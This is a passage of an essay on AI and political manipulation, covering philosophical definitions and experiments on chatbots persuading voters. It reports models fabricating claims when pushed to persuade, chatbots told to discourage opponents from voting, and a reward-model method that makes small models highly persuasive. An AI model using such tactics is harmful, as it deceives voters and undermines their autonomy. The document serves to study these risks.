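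Pressure raises another problem. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't make his parents believe anything false, and their irritation is appropriate. Noggle replies in his 2025 book that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. In his encyclopedia entry, he leaves open whether this will convince anyone. Parents who buy the phone to get some peace may have made a sensible trade rather than a mistake.

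### Indifference to reasons

Klenk moves the test from the target's state of mind to how the influencer chose the method. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

- They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Roughly, the test is whether the influencer would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but later changed the term to "indifferent" because manipulators often take great care over everything except revealing reasons.

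Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies the test to a fraudster who uses AI to write a text message posing as a child in distress, and to a campaign that picks pictures of foreign-looking people because the pictures stir up xenophobia. Ruth's third and fourth messages are much like these. The campaign chose the picture because fear works on her, and telling her so wouldn't change its reason for choosing it.

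A rise in burglaries is a real reason to vote for someone who promises more police, and a campaigner isn't indifferent in Klenk's sense if they send Ruth the figure to show her that reason. Under Klenk's definition, avoiding manipulation requires concern for the reasons in favour of what the influencer wants, but not balance, so honest one-sided advocacy needn't be manipulative.

Even the balanced argument can be manipulation. Suppose the campaign's software tested 50 messages and sent Ruth the balanced one because voters like her respond well to balance. It would have sent her lies if they had scored higher. The same argument could be honest persuasion if it came from another campaign.

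If that is right, nobody can identify manipulation just by reading the message. Klenk accepts this and notes that "you promised to give it to me!" could belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. A filter that scans a chatbot's answers for manipulative wording would miss a lot of manipulation. An auditor would also have to look at the system prompt and at what post-training rewarded.

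The main objection to this definition is that it covers too much. The job applicant in the smart suit would wear it whether or not it revealed anything about their abilities, so under this definition they seem to be manipulating the interviewer. Klenk concedes that much ordinary selling also counts, as does much of what parents do with small children, but replies that manipulation isn't by definition wrong. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but such a broad definition is a poor basis for a ban on manipulating voters, since most campaign posters would break the ban.

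| Message | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state (by the sender's own standards) | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced argument | No, if the sender is open | No | Only if the campaign would have sent anything that worked |
| True but one-sided facts | Only if they seem to come from a neutral source | Only if the campaign thinks the missing figures matter more | Not if the campaign meant to show Ruth a real reason |
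| Frightening message | Yes, unless Ruth knows about the tailoring | Only if the campaign thinks the fear is excessive | Yes |
| Cloned voice with a false date | Yes, if it deceives her | Yes | Yes |

The cloned voice counts as manipulation under all of the definitions, though for different reasons. A rule against deceiving people about when to vote therefore doesn't depend on philosophers resolving their other disagreements.

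Some philosophers doubt that any single definition will work. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that manipulation has typical features, such as deceptiveness, but that none of them is necessary. Others list several criteria. Klenk discusses a 2021 paper on aligning language agents in which Kenton and colleagues count trickery, pressure and bypassing reason as manipulation. They preferred a wide definition because it seemed safer, but admitted that theirs might be too wide.

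Barnhill makes a more practical suggestion: identify exactly which feature of an influence seems objectionable, then ask whether it is. In Ruth's third message, that feature could be the use of her posts, the exaggerated danger or the hour it arrived. The campaign could fix any one of these without fixing the others, so it helps to know which one people object to.

### Whether manipulation is always wrong

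Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which seems justified. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection to it.

Harm to the target can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. If a charity secretly played on Ruth's fear of crime to get her to register to vote, she might benefit, but it would have been better to persuade her openly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that the deeper harm of online manipulation is that it challenges individual autonomy.

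Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices and so don't take choice away. She also doubts that autonomous people would want to avoid all manipulation, because courtship is full of it. The usual answer to her first point is that false beliefs can stop people from achieving what they have chosen. This is clearly true of the cloned voice, since Ruth has decided to vote and won't be able to. Buss's argument is stronger against calling the frightening picture a violation of autonomy, because Ruth still knows who the candidates are and can vote for either. But people expect some artifice in courtship, and Ruth didn't expect a campaign to search her posts for what frightened her.

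### Manipulation without intention

Now suppose that nobody in the campaign thought of frightening Ruth. The staff told a model to raise her support for the challenger. It tried several approaches, and messages about burglary worked best, so she still gets the same picture at the same hour.

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intended it to be hidden, so this may not qualify. Noggle's 1996 definition has a similar problem because it refers to an attempt to produce a faulty state of mind. But it would be strange if a campaign could avoid the charge of manipulation simply by not asking how its software got results.

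The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to deal with apparent manipulation by machines. One could say that manipulation never needs an intention, or that it always does and so a machine without intentions can't manipulate. One could also say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation back to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

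Klenk's test can apply to the model itself if we ask about its function. A feature that selects whatever raises support doesn't have the function of revealing reasons, so its influence is manipulative even if no one intends it to be. Klenk compares generative AI to what Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without concern for whether it is true. But Klenk also recognizes the risk that every generative system would then count as manipulative, in which case the test wouldn't distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

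Prunkl distinguishes between AI systems as tools and as agents. A system is a tool when people have decided what it should do and use it to carry out their plan. It behaves more like an agent when it finds its own means to a goal, possibly one nobody foresaw.

Her example of a tool is Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, published in 2014. Without the users' knowledge, researchers changed some feeds to show mostly positive posts from friends and others to show mostly negative ones. The users' own posts then shifted, on average, toward the tone of the posts they saw. This shows a change in what people wrote, but not necessarily in how they felt. Some may have just matched their friends' tone.

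Prunkl counts the experiment as manipulation because the influence was hidden and exploited people's empathy. The software only applied the researchers' rule to a very large number of feeds, so responsibility is easy to assign.

YouTube's recommendations are a mixed case. The company wanted to show relevant videos and measured relevance by time spent watching. Increasingly extreme videos kept people watching, so the algorithm recommended them. Prunkl doubts that the programmers intended this, but the company had a commercial interest in the result and tolerated it.

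In Ruth's case, too, the model was both a tool and an agent. The campaign used it to win votes, but it found the fear by itself. Prunkl's distinction is useful here because the two roles need different precautions. Limits on what campaigns may use AI for would address the model's role as a tool, but to address its role as an agent, developers would also have to test what methods their models find when someone asks only for results.

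The encyclopedia's answer about careless designers is probably the most useful one for elections, if it also covers the people who deploy a system. It doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions, and it means somebody can be held responsible. A campaign that tells software to win votes by any effective means should expect some of those means to be manipulative.

### A new kind of threat or more of an old one

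Floridi has warned of "hypersuasion", which Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, explains as influence that is "irresistible, overpowering, and yet cheap and easy to deploy at scale". Showing that influence is irresistible and overpowering requires different evidence from showing that it is cheap and easy to deploy at scale.

Irresistible influence would be a new kind of threat. If voters couldn't resist a message, their votes would no longer express their judgement, and it would hardly matter whether the message was true. But even a large average effect in an experiment wouldn't show that a message was irresistible.

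Cheap influence at scale is largely an old threat. Klenk says generative AI "aggravates" existing concerns about online manipulation. Susser and colleagues argued in 2019 that digital technology makes people's weaknesses easy to find, adapts to each user and reaches enormous numbers of people. A human canvasser who read Ruth's posts and frightened her on the doorstep would have done her about the same wrong.

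An increase in an old threat can still be a serious change. A campaign would need a large staff to frighten every anxious voter in the city door to door, and one of the staff might refuse or talk to a journalist, as Wylie did about Cambridge Analytica. A campaign that needs only a model and two employees is less likely to have a whistleblower.

AI influence is most plausibly something new when no person intended it. Klenk asks how we should judge a system that misleads people when no identifiable human intention explains it. Unlike the rumours that have always misled voters without anyone intending it, such a system can try a different approach on each listener and keep the one that works.

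## Experiments on how far AI conversations move voters

Experiments with more than 30,000 people have measured how far AI conversations move political opinions. The average shifts range from under two points on a 100-point scale, for a famous presidential candidate, to about 15 for a state ballot question. These shifts are large by the standards of political campaigning, but they fall far short of the irresistible influence that Floridi's word "hypersuasion" suggests.

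### The American election of 2024

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), ran four experiments. For the largest, they recruited 2,306 Americans through online survey platforms about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), and their chance of voting on a similar scale. They also chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it.

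A computer then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The system prompt contained the person's ratings and chosen topic, along with an instruction to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants gave their ratings again.

Waldron (2026) reports for Cornell University, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that, in conversations about policy, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Conversations about personality had less effect. Among all participants, including those who already agreed with their chatbot, the two chatbots' groups ended up 2.9 points apart.

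Shifts this small may not change any votes. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published referee reports on the work, one referee pointed out that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Some stated votes did change, however, when Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Harris's share rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

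The chatbots also encouraged their candidate's supporters to vote and tried to talk opponents out of voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote wouldn't change the result. Supporters' stated chance of voting rose by about 2.5 points, even though at least half had already put it at 100. The attempt to keep opponents at home had no detectable effect.

### Massachusetts, Canada and Poland

The effects were larger on a less familiar question. In 2024 Massachusetts voted on whether to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues recruited about 500 people to discuss the measure with a chatbot, while a control group talked with one that tried to persuade them that cats are better than dogs.

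Strong opponents of the measure who heard the case for it were 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents in the control group. Support among strong supporters who heard the case against it dropped by 5.6 points. A chatbot argued for a yes vote with half of the people in between and for a no vote with the rest, and the two halves finished 22.7 points apart. The smallest groups had only about 50 people each, so the margins of error are wide (roughly 6 to 24 points for the strong opponents). Opinions about legalising cannabis hardly moved, which suggests that people were responding to arguments about the measure rather than just becoming more relaxed about drugs.

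In 2025 the researchers repeated the candidate experiment before the Canadian federal election, with Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish presidential election, with Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki. Waldron reports that opposition voters shifted by about 10 points in both countries.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference between the two chatbots' groups | Gap in stated vote |
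|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

Each gap in the table combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot alone moved the average participant by about 5 points. The gaps for these two countries include only the participants whose chatbots could argue in any way, 766 in Canada and 523 in Poland. The other participants talked with restricted versions, such as ones that had to avoid facts.

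It is unclear why Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans. Americans had known Trump for years and may have had little left to learn about him. The researchers also used different models in 2025 and didn't design the experiments to compare countries.

### How much lasted

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimated persistence from how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one:

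later change = *a* + *b* × immediate change + *c* × starting rating

Both changes are relative to the rating before the conversation. A *b* of 1 would mean that the whole change lasted, and 0 that none of it did. For candidate preference *b* was 0.34, so about a third lasted. It was still 0.25 on the pessimistic assumption that everyone who did not return had gone back to their old opinion.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot but how far they moved was not random. Someone whose support for Trump was already falling might have shifted during the conversation and kept the new view regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Lin and colleagues reply that little else could have changed in eight minutes.

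A simpler test is to compare the two groups at follow-up. About 26% of the original gap in preference remained, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers rightly say the follow-up had too few people to detect an effect of that size, so it is unclear whether the chatbots had any lasting effect on preference. They found a lasting gain of 3 percentage points in stated votes for Harris and none for Trump.

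### Less accurate arguments for the right

Lin and colleagues had another AI model search the web and score the accuracy of each chatbot message from 0 to 100. Messages for Trump scored about 22 points lower on average than messages for Harris. With unrestricted chatbots, messages for the right-wing candidate scored about 6 points lower in Poland and 2 in Canada. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe claims for right-leaning candidates as "substantially more inaccurate" across countries. That description fits the American figures much better than the Canadian ones.

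The American gap in accuracy is unlikely to come from one biased model, because twelve other models given the same prompts also produced less accurate opening arguments for Trump. The average judgment of a panel of about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans matched the automated verdict on all 80 statements they reviewed.

However, the scores mix falsehood with one-sidedness. The checking model gave 0 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency, in both cases partly for bias. A 22-point gap therefore doesn't mean that 22% more of the statements were false. Vargiu and Nai think the models may have less information that supports one side. Whatever the cause, voters who get their arguments from the same chatbot could receive worse information about one candidate than about the other, even if its operator has instructed it to stick to facts.

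### Comparison with campaign advertisements

Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object to these comparisons because the experiments had different participants and settings.

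An experiment in August 2025 directly compared the effects of a video and a chatbot conversation. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and a placebo group watched something unrelated to politics. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points.

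The researchers had planned the same test for arguments against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment, which put the video's effect at 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The chatbots therefore persuaded voters more than the video did, by about half on immigration. They also had more time, since the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns. A campaign can show a voter the same advertisement many times, but few voters would sit through the same argument with a chatbot repeatedly. The comparison is fair for a single exposure, but it doesn't show which method would win a campaign more votes for the same money.

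In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models, on 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These pooled figures have wide margins of error, about 10 points either way for Claude, but the order was the same on both issues. Claude also had the largest effects in the August experiment. Across the two experiments, a model refused to argue its assigned side in only one conversation.

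These percentages aren't comparable with the ratings in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues recorded whether people supported a policy at all, so a participant who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted as a full change.

### AI against champion debaters

Outperforming a short video is a modest result if a skilled person could do the same. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, an earlier meta-analysis of eight studies with 20,184 participants, found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans.

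Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set recent models against much stronger opponents. In three experiments, British participants gave their views on one of 10 policy proposals and then discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders were:

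- ordinary people from a survey platform
- the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- competitive debaters, including four world champions
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm

The researchers tried to help the expert debaters perform as well as possible. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

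| Persuader | Effect compared with a non-political chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching from a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what the AI would have written at each point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. In the debater and layperson experiments, the best human persuader was an estimated 4 points behind the AI. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

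The AI normally produced 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The AI seems to win mainly because it can supply far more information in the same conversation. The result is evidence that it has not discovered an irresistible technique.

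The effects also faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that held such conversations in January would keep little of the effect by an autumn election unless it repeated them, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

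### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

The chatbot does not have to argue for a candidate in these conversations. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and later trials examined why.

One possibility was that people defer to a machine because they think it is objective. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people. Researchers described the same AI to some participants as an AI and to others as a human expert, and it reduced false beliefs about equally in both cases. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes trials that each changed one feature of the conversation. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. Making the AI argue without facts was the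 only change that led the researchers to doubt that at least half of the effect would survive.

Beliefs about elections may be harder to shift. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a University of Maryland study, found that short factual rebuttals from an AI, even polite and personalised ones, rarely changed beliefs tied to party identity or deep mistrust. The chatbot sometimes failed to follow its instructions and made unsupported claims, so a more reliable chatbot might have changed more beliefs.

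*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, tested whether the same method can also promote conspiracy theories. In the study, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI that argued for the theory raised belief in it, and participants rated this AI more highly than the one that argued against. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o did little to prevent the increase in belief. A second conversation that corrected the claims reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to create them.

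On most accounts of autonomy, a voter who gives up a false belief about election fraud after seeing good evidence is better able to choose. But researchers can't tell from the size of the opinion change whether the chatbot persuaded the voter with good evidence or in some other way.

### Limits of the experiments

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. They read long messages to the end because that was the task, but at home many would have closed the window. David Rand, a senior author of the candidate experiments, told Waldron that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which is "a high bar to clear". The people who do engage may also be unusually open to persuasion. In Canada, participants who trusted AI more beforehand seemed to move further.

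A real campaign also has an opposing side. Lin and colleagues' participants heard from one chatbot and rated the candidates minutes later, before they could hear the other side from a friend or a rival advertisement. The researchers did not check how participants later voted. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured one real action, which was how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to charity. The AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers, but giving away a few pence is a smaller step than changing sides in an election.

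Lin and colleagues told American participants that they were talking with an AI and that it was "neutral and non-judgemental", and disclosed its instructions in the debriefing. This differs from the account in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the candidate experiments, which says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The American results therefore don't show how well an AI persuades people who have been warned, and they can't support the assumption that real voters would be easier to persuade because they are less on their guard. *Just the Facts* does test a warning and found that it made little difference, although people may be warier of a chatbot that promotes a candidate than of one that disputes a conspiracy theory.

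### Why a changed mind isn't proof of lost autonomy

Lin and colleagues' chatbots said, correctly, that Harris wanted to keep the Affordable Care Act. They also said that she supported Medicare for All, a position she no longer held in 2024. If one Trump supporter moved 4 points towards Harris after reading the first claim and another moved 4 points after reading the second, they would contribute equally to the average shift, but the second person's new opinion would rest partly on a mistake.

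Chen and colleagues treat persuasion itself as legitimate. A referee who reviewed the candidate experiments suggested that readers might find the results "mildly reassuring", because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, while cable news and relatives have well-known flaws.

Some of the experiments' evidence about how people changed their minds is worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Rational persuasion depends on people being able to examine the reasons they are given, and these participants mostly couldn't pick out the bad ones during a 14-minute chat. The same was true when the persuader was human.

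The American instructions described the chatbots as "neutral". Participants had good reason to believe this, so by Susser and colleagues' definition the chatbots' influence was hidden, even where every fact was correct. The researchers had a scientific reason and told participants afterwards, but a party that called its own chatbot neutral would have neither excuse.

Christman's test is whether people still accept the change once they know how it came about. The American follow-up comes close to this, because participants had presumably been debriefed by then, but the researchers asked only for their current preferences. If two-thirds of the change had disappeared, some people may have rejected it after learning about the chatbot's instructions, while others may have forgotten the conversation.

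A chatbot that fails to change voters has not necessarily respected their autonomy. The chatbots instructed to talk opponents out of voting failed, and average turnout intentions barely moved, but a voter who later read the instructions could still reasonably object to them.

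## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

The AI that beat champion debaters lost its lead when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, had already suggested that AI's persuasiveness comes mainly from the amount of information it provides. The project ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant to measure how much each added to its persuasiveness.

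Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then discussed it with a chatbot that argued for the position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again. Participants could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

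These figures come from the preprint. The abstract of the *Science* version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the same numbers of participants, models, issues and checked claims, and the same headline effects. However, an online summary of the article gives 42,357 participants, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

### Model size and post-training

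| What the researchers changed | Comparison | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 pp |
| The developer's own post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 pp |
| Reward model, open models | With and without | 2.32 pp |
| Reward model, companies' models | With and without | 0.63 pp |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | With and without | 0.26 pp (could be chance) |
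| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Against an instruction just to be persuasive | 2.29 pp |
| Personalisation | With and without | 0.43 pp |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same basic chat training. Among models that companies had post-trained in different ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which were probably much larger. It beat the earlier version of GPT-4o by more than the researchers' trend line predicts from 100 times as much computing.

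The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which achieved almost nothing. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. It worked like this:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, so that it could predict from a conversation so far how much the participant's opinion would change.
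2. Each time a participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the third experiment).
3. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Choosing among drafts raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive model without going through a large company or its safeguards. The companies' own models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

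### Eight ways to argue

In each conversation, the chatbot followed one of eight randomly chosen prompts. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to imitate the mix of techniques in parliamentary debates. One told it to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out someone's views at length before arguing. Another described all the strategies and let the chatbot choose.

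The most effective prompt, which told the chatbot to provide facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the simplest prompt's 8.3. The second-best prompt beat the simplest by only 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than using no particular strategy, although both have worked for human campaigners. People may care less about being listened to by a machine than by a person.

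### Information density

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also did both tasks for 198 messages, and their results largely matched the software's, with correlations of 0.87 for the counts and 0.84 for accuracy. Those messages all came from one version of GPT-4o, so the software's results for other models are less certain.

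Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' models.

This evidence is limited because the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A chatbot told to provide facts may also sound more like an expert, which could itself persuade people. With only eight prompts to compare, the correlation between the density of claims and persuasion could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

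The later experiments with debaters make the explanation more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and 12 from the AI that had to write at human length and speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion and mattered more than the number of words. It may also explain why coaching helped the debaters so little. Coaching added only 1.6 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would add about half a point.

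Making more claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for autonomy, because in the last case people are responding to the number of reasons and hardly to the reasons themselves.

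### The cost in accuracy

On average the chatbots were fairly accurate, with 81% of their claims scoring above 50 out of 100. But the changes that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 points in the open models. Imitation training raised accuracy by about 5 points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

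Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how far a chatbot could shift opinion under the most favourable conditions. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points in the preprint. Rand, also a senior author of this project, gave Waldron a figure of 25 after publication.

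Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were inaccurate gives a rough idea of what participants read:

average condition: 5.6 claims × 16.0% ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims

most persuasive conditions: 22.1 claims × 29.7% ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims

That leaves about 4.7 accurate claims in the average condition and 15.5 in the most persuasive ones. People who talked with the most persuasive chatbots read about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. Whether these people appear to have learned more or to have been badly misinformed depends on which claims are counted.

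### Whether false claims persuade better

False claims might make a chatbot more persuasive, or a chatbot might get things wrong because it says so much. Waldron reports that Rand suspects the second explanation, in which a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up.

Two results in the *Science* experiments support him. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less persuasive, though the change could be due to chance. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims didn't go with more persuasion for a given total number of claims. The first result is weak evidence of how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest chatbot would be, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

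Even if inaccuracy is a by-product, false claims can still help the persuader. In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If an invented claim works as well as a true one, a chatbot that has run out of true claims can persuade more by inventing others. Preventing this would make it somewhat less persuasive, as happened in the conspiracy experiments when researchers told the AI to use only accurate information.

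Training a model to persuade can also teach it to fabricate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court, using a fixed list of evidence. Another AI played a sceptical juror, and the training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far the juror moved towards a conviction. The models made about one fabricated claim per case at first and more than six after 100 training steps. Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind, although logical argument also worked. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications.

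This result is compatible with the by-product explanation for the British experiments. The reward model there only chose between drafts, whereas Wei and colleagues changed the persuader itself and used a machine as the juror, which may have been easier to fool than a person. But their result is a reason to expect more fabrication if developers start training models directly on how much they change people's minds. The best remedy in these trials combined guidance on honest tactics with penalties for dishonest ones.

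### The dispute over personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to individuals added an average of 0.43 points to a chatbot's persuasive effect, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. Since Cambridge Analytica, many people have expected AI to persuade mainly in this way. The researchers tested three methods of personalisation. They gave the chatbot the participant's first rating and written reasons, trained models on conversations that also included details such as age and party, or used a reward model to choose replies based on all this information. No method added more than 1 point.

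Other experiments seem to show much larger effects. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than those who debated a person without the facts.

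That 81% isn't the effect of personalisation, because it also includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a gap small enough to be chance. Dividing one figure by the other gives an estimate for personalisation alone:

1.81 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.48

The personal facts raised GPT-4's odds by about half. This estimate was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04) and came from 150 debates in each group. Estimates that are barely significant in a small experiment tend to be too high.

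Differences in design may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three stages. They suspect that the personal facts helped it choose which issues to raise, since its writing style didn't change. That choice matters much more to a debater with six sentences than to a chatbot that can make 20 claims and cover nearly everything. A computer also assigned their participants a side to argue, so what they wrote revealed little about their own views. In the British experiments, people discussed their own opinions, and even a chatbot with no personal data could learn what mattered to them as they talked.

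Other studies mostly measured how persuasive people thought a message was. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), 1,788 people judged short advertisements and political appeals that ChatGPT had written for particular personalities or moral values. People tended to prefer the messages that suited them. Of the 33 effects, most of which concerned perceived persuasiveness, 20 were statistically significant. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used the same kind of measure and found that people rated real Facebook political advertisements as more persuasive when the wording matched their personality. Such ratings can be misleading. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

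The measured effect of personalisation also depends on the comparison message. Matz and colleagues mostly compared messages that fitted a person with messages written for somebody else. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals written for the wrong person did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. Comparison with a poorly fitting message can therefore make personalisation look more powerful than it is. When Matz and colleagues used generic advertisements for comparison, personalised ones raised what people said they would pay for a weekend in Rome by $117 but had no clear effect on what they would pay for trainers.

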